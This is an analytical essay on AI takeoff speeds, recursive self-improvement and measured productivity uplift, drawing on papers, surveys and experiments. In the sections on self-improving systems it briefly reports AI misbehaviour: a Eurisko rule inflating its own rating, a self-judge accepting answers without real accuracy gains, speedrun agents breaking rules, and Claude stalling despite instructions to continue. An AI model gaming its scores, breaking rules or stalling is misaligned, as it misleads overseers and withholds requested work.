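Gradual automation can also end in a surge without any leap. Suppose that a research project consists of steps that follow one another and that AI takes over a share s of the time they need. If AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 1 − s of the original time, which gives:

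speed-up = 1/(1 − s)

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. The same arithmetic applies to automating research. If a project takes ten months, automating half of it saves five months and doubles the speed. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation saves only 27 days, but it makes research ten times faster, because the project then takes three days instead of a month.

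| Share of the time automated | Speed-up if AI works instantly | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

If the automated share of research rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, research is 1.25 times as fast after two years, twice as fast after five, and ten times as fast after nine. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the same pattern in Tom Davidson's account of takeoff, where early systems help AI research a little and later ones speed it up many times over.

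That example leaves out the feedback, since faster research should also speed up the automating. Suppose automating each ten percentage points of the work takes a year of research at the original pace. Automating the first half then takes three years and nine months, the next 40 points take a little over 14 months, and the last ten take 18 days. Even if AI is only ten times as fast as people, the last ten points take less than two months. So even if technology progresses steadily for years, the last stretch could take only weeks.

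Much depends on whether that last tenth is as easy to automate as the first. If it consists of the judgements AI is worst at, automation could stall at 90 per cent and the speed-up would stay at tenfold. Chan and colleagues say that data are lacking on which research tasks will resist automation and how much they would slow progress. They also report Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If those were shares of a project's time, the formula would put the speed-up at 1.01 in March and 1.35 in August, an increase of about a third.

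The formula also assumes that people whose steps are taken over by AI do not help with the remaining steps. If they did, the gains would be larger. In a project with two equally long steps and equally large teams, automating the first step doubles the speed, and moving its team to the second could double it again. With 90 per cent of the time automated and ten times as many people on what is left, the speed-up would be at most 100-fold instead of tenfold. Duplicated effort would reduce this gain. If ten times as many people get results only about 3.2 times as fast, the speed-up is about 32-fold.

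On an assembly line, where every team is already busy with a different project, automating some stations may not speed up output unless people move to the remaining ones, which were already working at full capacity. The formula fits research better where each project has to wait for the results of the one before.

Its other assumption is that more of one kind of work can't make up for less of another, but to some extent it can. A laboratory short of good judgement might run a thousand cheap experiments instead of ten well-chosen ones, and would then depend less on its slowest step. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the extreme case for the whole economy, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and total output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose AI's output triples every year. Four years before it equals human output, AI adds about 1 per cent to what people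 produce. A year before, it adds a third. When the two are equal, total output has doubled, and a year later it has doubled again.

Slow gains followed by a surge therefore also occur with perfect substitution. The difference is that growth eventually settles at a tripling every year, with no last human task to remove. This case is also almost exactly on the border of Christiano's test, because output takes about four years to double the first time and one year the second. A few per cent of ordinary economic growth could determine whether it counts as a slow takeoff.

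### What AI researchers expected

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), AI researchers mostly described a gradual path when asked about automated research. The study invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The questions included how AI would speed up AI research and whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

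Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then takes over parts of projects while people set the direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles. One participant thought a model that is really good at coding is already almost very good at machine learning research. Participants' predictions differed on what happens once AI works autonomously. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They cited computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five.

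The split was largely between people at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvements, and academics, who more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Participants suggested this could be because company researchers have watched the progress from inside, because believers are more likely to join these companies, or because the companies have an interest in exaggerating. One said that raising such ideas in academic circles risked getting you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

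Researchers can expect a clear path without expecting a sudden crossing. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement doesn't exist until somebody gets it working, and thought it would be "much more gradual". Another liked the word "singularity" because they thought it was impossible to see what building something that improves itself so quickly would look like. The same researcher still estimated a timeline for progress, with time horizons doubling every four months and 40-hour tasks about five doublings away, which works out to spring 2027.

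Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that generating ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. If they are right, the last few rows of the table matter most, because the small share of work still done by humans would determine the speed of everything else.

Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus, and their sample could not support one. Only 14 per cent of the people they invited took part, many participants had published on related topics or were recruited through personal contacts, and one author devised the categories alone. The definition they gave participants also influenced the discussion. It described an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth" that becomes self-sustaining "past a certain point". Steady exponential growth would satisfy the first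 part without any acceleration, and the second part presupposes a threshold.

### Whether anyone would notice

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected increasing internal use, but doesn't explain the difference. If companies do keep such models internal, outsiders could miss even an abrupt change for as long as the company involved stayed quiet.

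Insiders would have trouble telling an acceleration from noise. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines an economy that doubles in 15 years and then in seven, and points out that an observer would first suspect a new mode of growth at the end of the second doubling, when it was well under way. With the doubling times that Chan and colleagues use, an observer waiting for two successive doublings, each shorter than the one before, would wait ten and a half months, and the pace would have more than doubled by then.

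The change would show up in the whole economy later still, because AI can improve steadily for years while it is too small a part of total output to matter. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and argues that people can only tell in retrospect whether a system transformed the world, since its effects depend on how they use it. This is a good objection to any threshold defined by effects on society. But the self-sustaining threshold depends on the strength of the research loop, which a company with good enough data could estimate in advance.

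Charts can also make progress look more gradual than it is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI progress up to late 2025 had no inflection point and treats this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But its main chart combines the growth of computing power with a standard formula for how performance improves with computing, so the line would have been smooth however much AI contributed to research. A second chart shows yearly gains on a popular test falling from 16.1 points to 3.6, but scores on that test cannot go above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models get near the top.

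### What each side would have predicted for 2025 and 2026

Christiano made his forecast in 2021, when OpenAI had just released its coding model Codex, which he considered not yet useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and lots of programmers adopted it. Coding assistants have since improved over many releases and now write most of the code at leading AI companies. This gradual improvement fits Christiano's forecast, though Yudkowsky had not ruled it out.

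Investment trends also support Christiano's view. He expected spending on AI and its hardware to climb towards trillions of dollars before a takeoff, with revenues on a similar scale. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. Revenues have not reached that level, but according to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are now investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

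Yudkowsky won the clearest bet between them. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it 16 per cent or more. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that an OpenAI model reached the gold standard in July 2025 under the same rules as the human contestants. Christiano had said beforehand that such a result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, but that it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. AI research is now very crowded, so the coding assistants are better evidence on that question.

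World output has not yet doubled within four years, so Christiano's test of a slow takeoff remains open. Yudkowsky could also repeat his 2021 argument that people will always be able to find earlier systems that foreshadowed the one that mattered. Christiano replied that a view that permits every outcome beforehand deserves no credit afterwards. Christiano's account requires a period in which people and AI together advance AI at twice the old speed, and then perhaps six months later at four times. If progress went straight from a modest speed-up to doublings every few weeks, that would favour Yudkowsky's view, unless automation had first risen gradually above 90 per cent.

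## AI systems that already improve themselves in narrow ways

Christiano expected mediocre self-improvement to come before great self-improvement, and examples of the mediocre kind are now easy to find. A system is narrowly self-improving if it changes something that determines its own later performance and so gets better at a limited range of tasks. Researchers use the label for very different systems, and four tests help tell them apart.

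1. Self-change: does the system alter itself, or only its output?
2. Better improver: does the alteration make it better at making further alterations?
3. Autonomy: does the loop run without people?
4. Continued gains: do the improvements keep coming, or do they level off?

The improver test is closest to the original idea of RSI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky defined RSI as an increase in a system's capacity to improve, and did not count better task performance alone. A coding agent that has learned to build better websites has improved, but it is a better improver only if it would now also be better at upgrading a coding agent.

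*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" for checking whether an agent has become better at improving code. Researchers give the first and tenth versions of the agent the same starting code and computing budget, and ask each to improve that code. They then test the two results on tasks not used in development. If the tenth version's result is better, the agent has become a better improver. Comparing the two versions' own scores can't show this, because the tenth may simply have inherited better code.

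Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report some related comparison, but only four run the swap test, which compares an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points on equal budgets. Only 22 per cent of the 90 check their results with more than one run of the whole loop, so many of the reported gains could come from one lucky run.

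A system's own scores can mislead in other ways. In one study that the audit cites, a model's built-in judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while the model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

### Eurisko and AlphaGo Zero

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a program called Eurisko around 1980. It stored its rules of thumb in the same form as everything else it reasoned about, so it could use them to rewrite each other, including the rules for making new rules. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the space war game Traveller. The organisers changed the game's rules, and Eurisko won again the next year.

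Lenat usually left Eurisko running overnight and removed its bad ideas in the morning. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. One rule got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Eurisko eventually stopped producing useful discoveries, and Lenat moved on to a project to give computers common-sense knowledge.

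DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go without examples of human play. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found better ones. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the system won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

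This was a real feedback loop, and it needed no people once it had started. In a longer run of 40 days, the program's rating rose quickly in the first few days and much more slowly in the last weeks. Its skill at Go was also no use for AI research, including the design of a better learning procedure, and its own procedure stayed exactly as DeepMind had written it.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

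Programming is a more promising field for such a loop, since AI systems consist partly of code. More than 20 years ago the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the change will help. In practice, such proofs are impossible for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced proof with trial and error.

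One such system starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and code that sets how the model works and gives it tools to run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

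After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had written themselves a more precise editing tool and had begun making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The gains carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used, replaced the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

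Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, however good its descendants became. That version's gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the upgraded agents were better at upgrading, but it falls short of a swap test because the two runs were soon working on different code. Otherwise, the paper assumes that an agent that scores well on coding tests is also good at modifying itself. That assumption could fail, because fixing a reported bug is a different job from thinking of a feature that a coding agent lacks.

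The system rewrote the instructions and tools around its language model, but the model itself stayed frozen. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving. They would like a later version to rewrite its own training script and produce a new model. That would remove the most important limit, the frozen model, but would cost far more.

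Related systems differ in how they search and in what they can change. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This measure is closer to the improver test than the agent's own score is. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits, with gains in more than one field. But permission to edit the improvement procedure doesn't make the procedure better, and Chen and colleagues list it among the things that don't count as evidence of a better improver.

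The machine learning conference ICLR held a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which ICLR (2026) described as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers, on topics from agents' memories to robot control. One title, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, is a warning to the whole field. If a company can get the same result by asking the original model many times and keeping the best answer, the improvement loop has added nothing, so a fair comparison has to give both methods the same computing budget. Another paper, *PostTrainBench*, listed among the talks in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), examines whether agents can automate post-training, which would extend the loop to the model itself.

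### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has already affected how a leading model was made. A user describes a problem and supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score solutions. Two Gemini models then propose changes to the program, a smaller one that produces many ideas quickly and a larger one that produces better ideas. The system runs and scores each new version, stores it in a database and uses promising versions in the prompts for the next round.

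Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* paper (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training code. This made that piece of code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speedup saves about 19 per cent of the code's running time, so the code must have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save.

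In this case, AlphaEvolve improves the training of the Gemini models it runs on, not its own code, so it benefits when a new Gemini model replaces the old one.

Cutting training time by 1 per cent raises training efficiency by a factor of about 1.01. Ordinary research raised the efficiency of training language models about 2.7-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, according to one of the estimates that Tadepalli averages. At that rate, researchers gain 1 per cent in less than four days, and AlphaEvolve would have to find nearly a hundred 1 per cent savings a year to keep up. METR (2026) cites lower estimates, of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, for training GPT-2, a small, older model. At those rates, a 1 per cent gain takes about a week.

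Now suppose that the saving comes back once per model generation, and that AlphaEvolve's ability to find savings rises in proportion to the efficiency already gained. This is a generous assumption, since nobody has shown that slightly cheaper training makes the next model any better at finding savings. A model family that was twice as efficient would then find a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1. After n generations, training efficiency has risen to:

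1 / (1 − 0.01n)

After ten generations the total gain is 11.1 per cent, whereas ten separate savings of 1 per cent with no feedback would give 10.6 per cent. This loop takes 50 generations to double efficiency, while ordinary progress at 2.7-fold a year doubles it in a little over eight months.

The growth exponent p in this example is about 2, well above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining growth. The formula has an asymptote at the hundredth generation, when AlphaEvolve would have to save 100 per cent of the training time. But the starting rate is so low that the loop would make no visible difference for decades.

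AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide, and work on this sort of code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. The saved working time may matter more than the 1 per cent saving in training time, because it speeds up other research. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips and reported that one of its circuits had gone into the silicon. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

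People remain closely involved. Google's chip designers checked one of AlphaEvolve's earlier circuits for correctness before adopting it, according to VentureBeat. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had meant to ask only after seeing AlphaEvolve's answer to their original question.

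### Automated experiments on small models

In March 2026, Karpathy built a much simpler loop called autoresearch. An AI agent changes something in the code that trains a small language model, such as the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the network), then runs the training for about five minutes. If the model predicts text better, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version.

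Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. About 97 per cent of the experiments produced no improvement, which matters little when each one uses few resources and needs no supervision. According to VentureBeat, the 20 changes together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had already spent a lot of time tuning this code by hand.

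Autoresearch fails the test of self-change because its agent runs on one model and improves another, far smaller one, so nothing it finds makes it a better researcher. According to the training site Data Science Dojo, a person also writes the instruction file that sets what the agent explores and its constraints. Still, discoveries made on small models can carry over to large ones. Muon, a training method that people invented while competing to train a small GPT model as fast as possible, was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

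That competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, allows a direct comparison between people and agents. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four were credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. METR's analyst rated all four as shallow or moderate in depth, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human entries. Four cases are also too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

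A larger trial followed in May. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the record to 2,930 steps, 2 per cent below the best human entry of 2,990.

The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they couldn't improve on their starting point. They needed fresh human records to keep going, and the winning entry was built around methods that people had published during the contest. Staff stepped in about 100 times, often to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method. Claude also kept stopping to wait for directions, despite instructions to carry on alone. The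 company calls its set-up a lower bound on what such agents can do, which is fair, since better instructions would fix some of these failures, though the lack of new ideas looks harder to fix that way.

METR has also measured how the agents' gains level off as spending rises. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget beyond which further progress on a problem is cheaper with people. According to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, each 1 per cent improvement on the speedrun costs roughly $2,500 when people do the work, so $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent. With budgets of up to $10,000, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved only 1 to 1.5 per cent, and their horizon was in the low thousands of dollars. Two older models made no real progress. Newer models, which METR had not yet tested, may well do better.

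### Anthropic's code-speed test

Anthropic runs a similar exercise every time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, made it 69.6 times as fast.

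Anthropic warns that these speed-up factors depend heavily on how much waste the starting code contains and don't describe the speed-up of a real training run. At a factor of 3, the code takes 33 per cent of its original time, at 52 it takes 1.9 per cent, and at 69.6 it takes 1.4 per cent. Experts had already optimised Gemini's code, so AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving there is a much better guide to what happens in production. The factors are useful for comparing models on the same task, where the improvement in under a year was very large.

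Claude starts from the same code each time and retains nothing from the exercise, so the exercise isn't a self-improvement loop. The scores rise because Anthropic has built a better model between attempts. They measure one skill that a loop would need, and Claude is now far better at it than people are.

Another experiment with Claude came closer to real research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring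 method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Success on scored tasks does not reliably predict how well a model can do the rest of a researcher's job. By June, recent Claude models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, but Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

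### The dispute over the word "self"

In nearly all these cases, people chose the goal and how to score the results. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, therefore denies that they are genuine RSI. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article for Der Spiegel, reports his two reasons. First, people still decide which piece of code the AI should improve, whereas a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Second, AI is too unreliable at judging its own results, so people have to check them. Yang thinks verification is the real gap. He was about to join OpenAI when he said this, so his doubts probably don't come from hostility to the industry.

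Salvaggio adds that a loop cut off from outside direction may deteriorate, like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into a howl. Agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks, and useful recursion needs variety. The speedrun agents partly support his view, since they got stuck without other people's ideas. But they got stuck at a good result, whereas the microphone comparison suggests their work would have become worse with each round.

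One reply is that the "self" in "self-improvement" was never meant so literally. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can run through a whole system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. The process is defined by the gains from one cycle adding to the capacity for the next, so more AI involvement in research isn't enough to show that it is happening.

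The research equation supports this reply because it has no term for who chose the goal. Acceleration can also be self-sustaining while humans still do research, as long as it doesn't depend on their number growing.

The objection matters more once we ask how much human work each round needs. Suppose an agent can run 700 useful experiments from one person's instruction file. If the next model can run 7,000 from the same file, research has grown tenfold with no extra people. But if it needs ten such files to do so, the people who write them will soon limit the pace. Checking results can limit it too, and Yang's point about verification is strongest here, because an AI that can't tell good changes from bad ones makes more work for its human reviewers as it gets faster.

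Better statistics could close part of that gap. When a system repeatedly uses the same test to choose among its own changes, some changes pass by luck. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which up to 20.7 per cent of the changes accepted under existing methods were false promotions of this kind, and a stricter procedure called REUSE reduced the share to zero. Such a procedure helps where a reliable test exists, but it doesn't help anyone decide what the test should measure.

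Yang and Salvaggio are right that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) has not arrived, but their argument leaves open whether companies are already in a weaker form of it, where people are still involved but each improvement speeds up the next. OpenAI presumably meant this weaker form when it wrote of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, a remark quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, thinks all the remaining obstacles have solutions that only need refining. He told Der Spiegel that he saw a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more confident. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 he saw a 60 per cent chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both have a stake in the answer, Clark through Anthropic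 and Clune as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months.

### Which systems pass which tests

| System | Changes itself? | Becomes a better improver? | Runs without people? | Do the gains continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Yes | To some extent | No | No, they dried up |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes, within Go | Yes, once started | They slowed sharply |
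| AlphaEvolve | Indirectly, through Gemini | Hardly, from the 1% saving | No | Yes, as people set new problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, except its language model | Probably, but no swap test | Yes, for 80 rounds | Unknown |
| Autoresearch | No | No | Yes, for two days, after written instructions | Unknown |
| Speedrun agents | No | No | No, about 100 interventions | Only with new human ideas |
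| Anthropic's code-speed test | No | No | Yes, within each run | Only from one model to the next |

None of these systems passes all four tests. AlphaGo Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine have the strongest claim to be improving themselves, but AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the model it depended on. AlphaEvolve has improved the training of a leading model, but each round of its loop gains less than ordinary research does in days. Nobody has yet reported a strong self-improvement loop that includes training the model itself.

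Narrow self-improvement is a poor threshold for an intelligence explosion, because Eurisko was rewriting its own rules in 1981 and no explosion followed.

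## Whether augmented humans already count

Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for Eurisko's first win, so the win was the joint work of a person and a program. People working with AI tools now do most AI research. If they build better tools, and those tools in turn improve their work, they could drive an intelligence explosion long before any machine can do research alone.

### Tools that help to make tools

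This idea is older than Good's article. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Engelbart argued that everyone relies on physical tools, language, methods and training to solve complex problems. He treated a person and these four aids as a single system that engineers could redesign. One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader for copying passages from old drafts into new ones. Its owner could write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. That would make it practical to keep more elaborate files, which would support more elaborate ways of working. To show the reverse effect, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made his writing slower, larger and more tiring. He suggested that a society with no better pencil would have kept different records and developed differently.

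One improvement therefore makes others possible, which people usually discover slowly, as new products reach the market. Engelbart wanted researchers to look for them deliberately. His laboratory, which Hanson later cited against Yudkowsky, used its own inventions to build the next ones. Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system and the person becomes no more intelligent. In that sense, he wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

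Vinge treated amplifying human intelligence as a separate route to the singularity. He thought it was probably much easier than pure AI, because the human brain already solves the hardest problems. He reckoned that even in 1993, someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", whose members would still have their evolved competitive instincts.

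### Tools, teams and bodies

Augmentation can mean external tools, teams of people and AI, or changes to the body. External tools are already widespread. Every word processor can do what Engelbart's typewriter did, and billions of people have used one without causing an intelligence explosion.

In a human–AI team, the AI carries out whole tasks and makes choices along the way. At Anthropic, people usually supply the goal and Claude works out the method. To compare their judgement, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then chose between the model's proposal and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per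 cent. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20 per cent. People therefore still contribute a good deal of judgement, though they could benefit from a model's second opinion.

Expertise still matters when people use AI. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a Harvard Business School study in which 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their own fields. AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13 per cent worse than experts at carrying out the work.

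The human contribution may not last. Vinge suggested letting human–computer teams into chess tournaments, and organisers began doing so a few years later. For a while, a good player with a program could beat the same program playing alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

Changes to the body have mattered least so far. Brain implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person a better researcher. Some companies rank embryos by predicted intelligence for prospective parents. Choosing among embryos this way would probably raise a child's IQ by a few points, but the child would need about 25 years to become a researcher, so genetic selection could hardly affect an explosion in the next two decades.

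### How much AI helps

How close human–AI teams come to an explosion depends partly on uplift, the ratio of what a person produces with AI to what they produce without it. METR ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. The programmers listed the tasks first, and METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each one.

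The programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24 per cent of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Economists who forecast the result predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

In screen recordings, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues also think the programmers knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add. They warn against applying the result to unfamiliar projects or later models.

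Later models probably did help, but it is hard to say how much. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. The original group now took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new group 4 per cent less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 25 per cent for the programmer whom AI helped most.

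METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and doesn't speed up the rest. If the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some participants switched to other work while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

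Surveys give much larger figures. In early 2026 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first experiment. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

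The largest figure comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower because many respondents might not have considered possible biases in their estimates, and it cited METR's research on overestimates. The company still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

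METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its lack of detail. Polling 130 people solves only the problem of sample size. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying staff who know exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean, ideally through an outside organisation.

Uplift can also be estimated from what people produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The result is almost the same whether extra code is a good substitute for other research work or a fairly poor one. It depends more on how much of the extra code is padding. In METR's first experiment, programmers wrote perhaps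 1.8 times as much code per task with AI, and correcting for similar padding at Anthropic would lower the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

The table converts the experiments' changes in time into uplift, so that a figure below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| Measurement | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, early 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | 0.84 (range 0.72 to 0.98) |
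| Follow-up, original group | 10 programmers | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, new group | 47 programmers | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 in value, 3 in speed |
| Poll at Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 |
| Estimate from code output, spring 2026 | Anthropic's technical staff | About 2.5 |

The rows cover different people, tasks and models. Part of the gap between the first and last rows is real progress, because the spring 2026 models were far better than those of a year earlier.

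### Why people misjudge their own uplift

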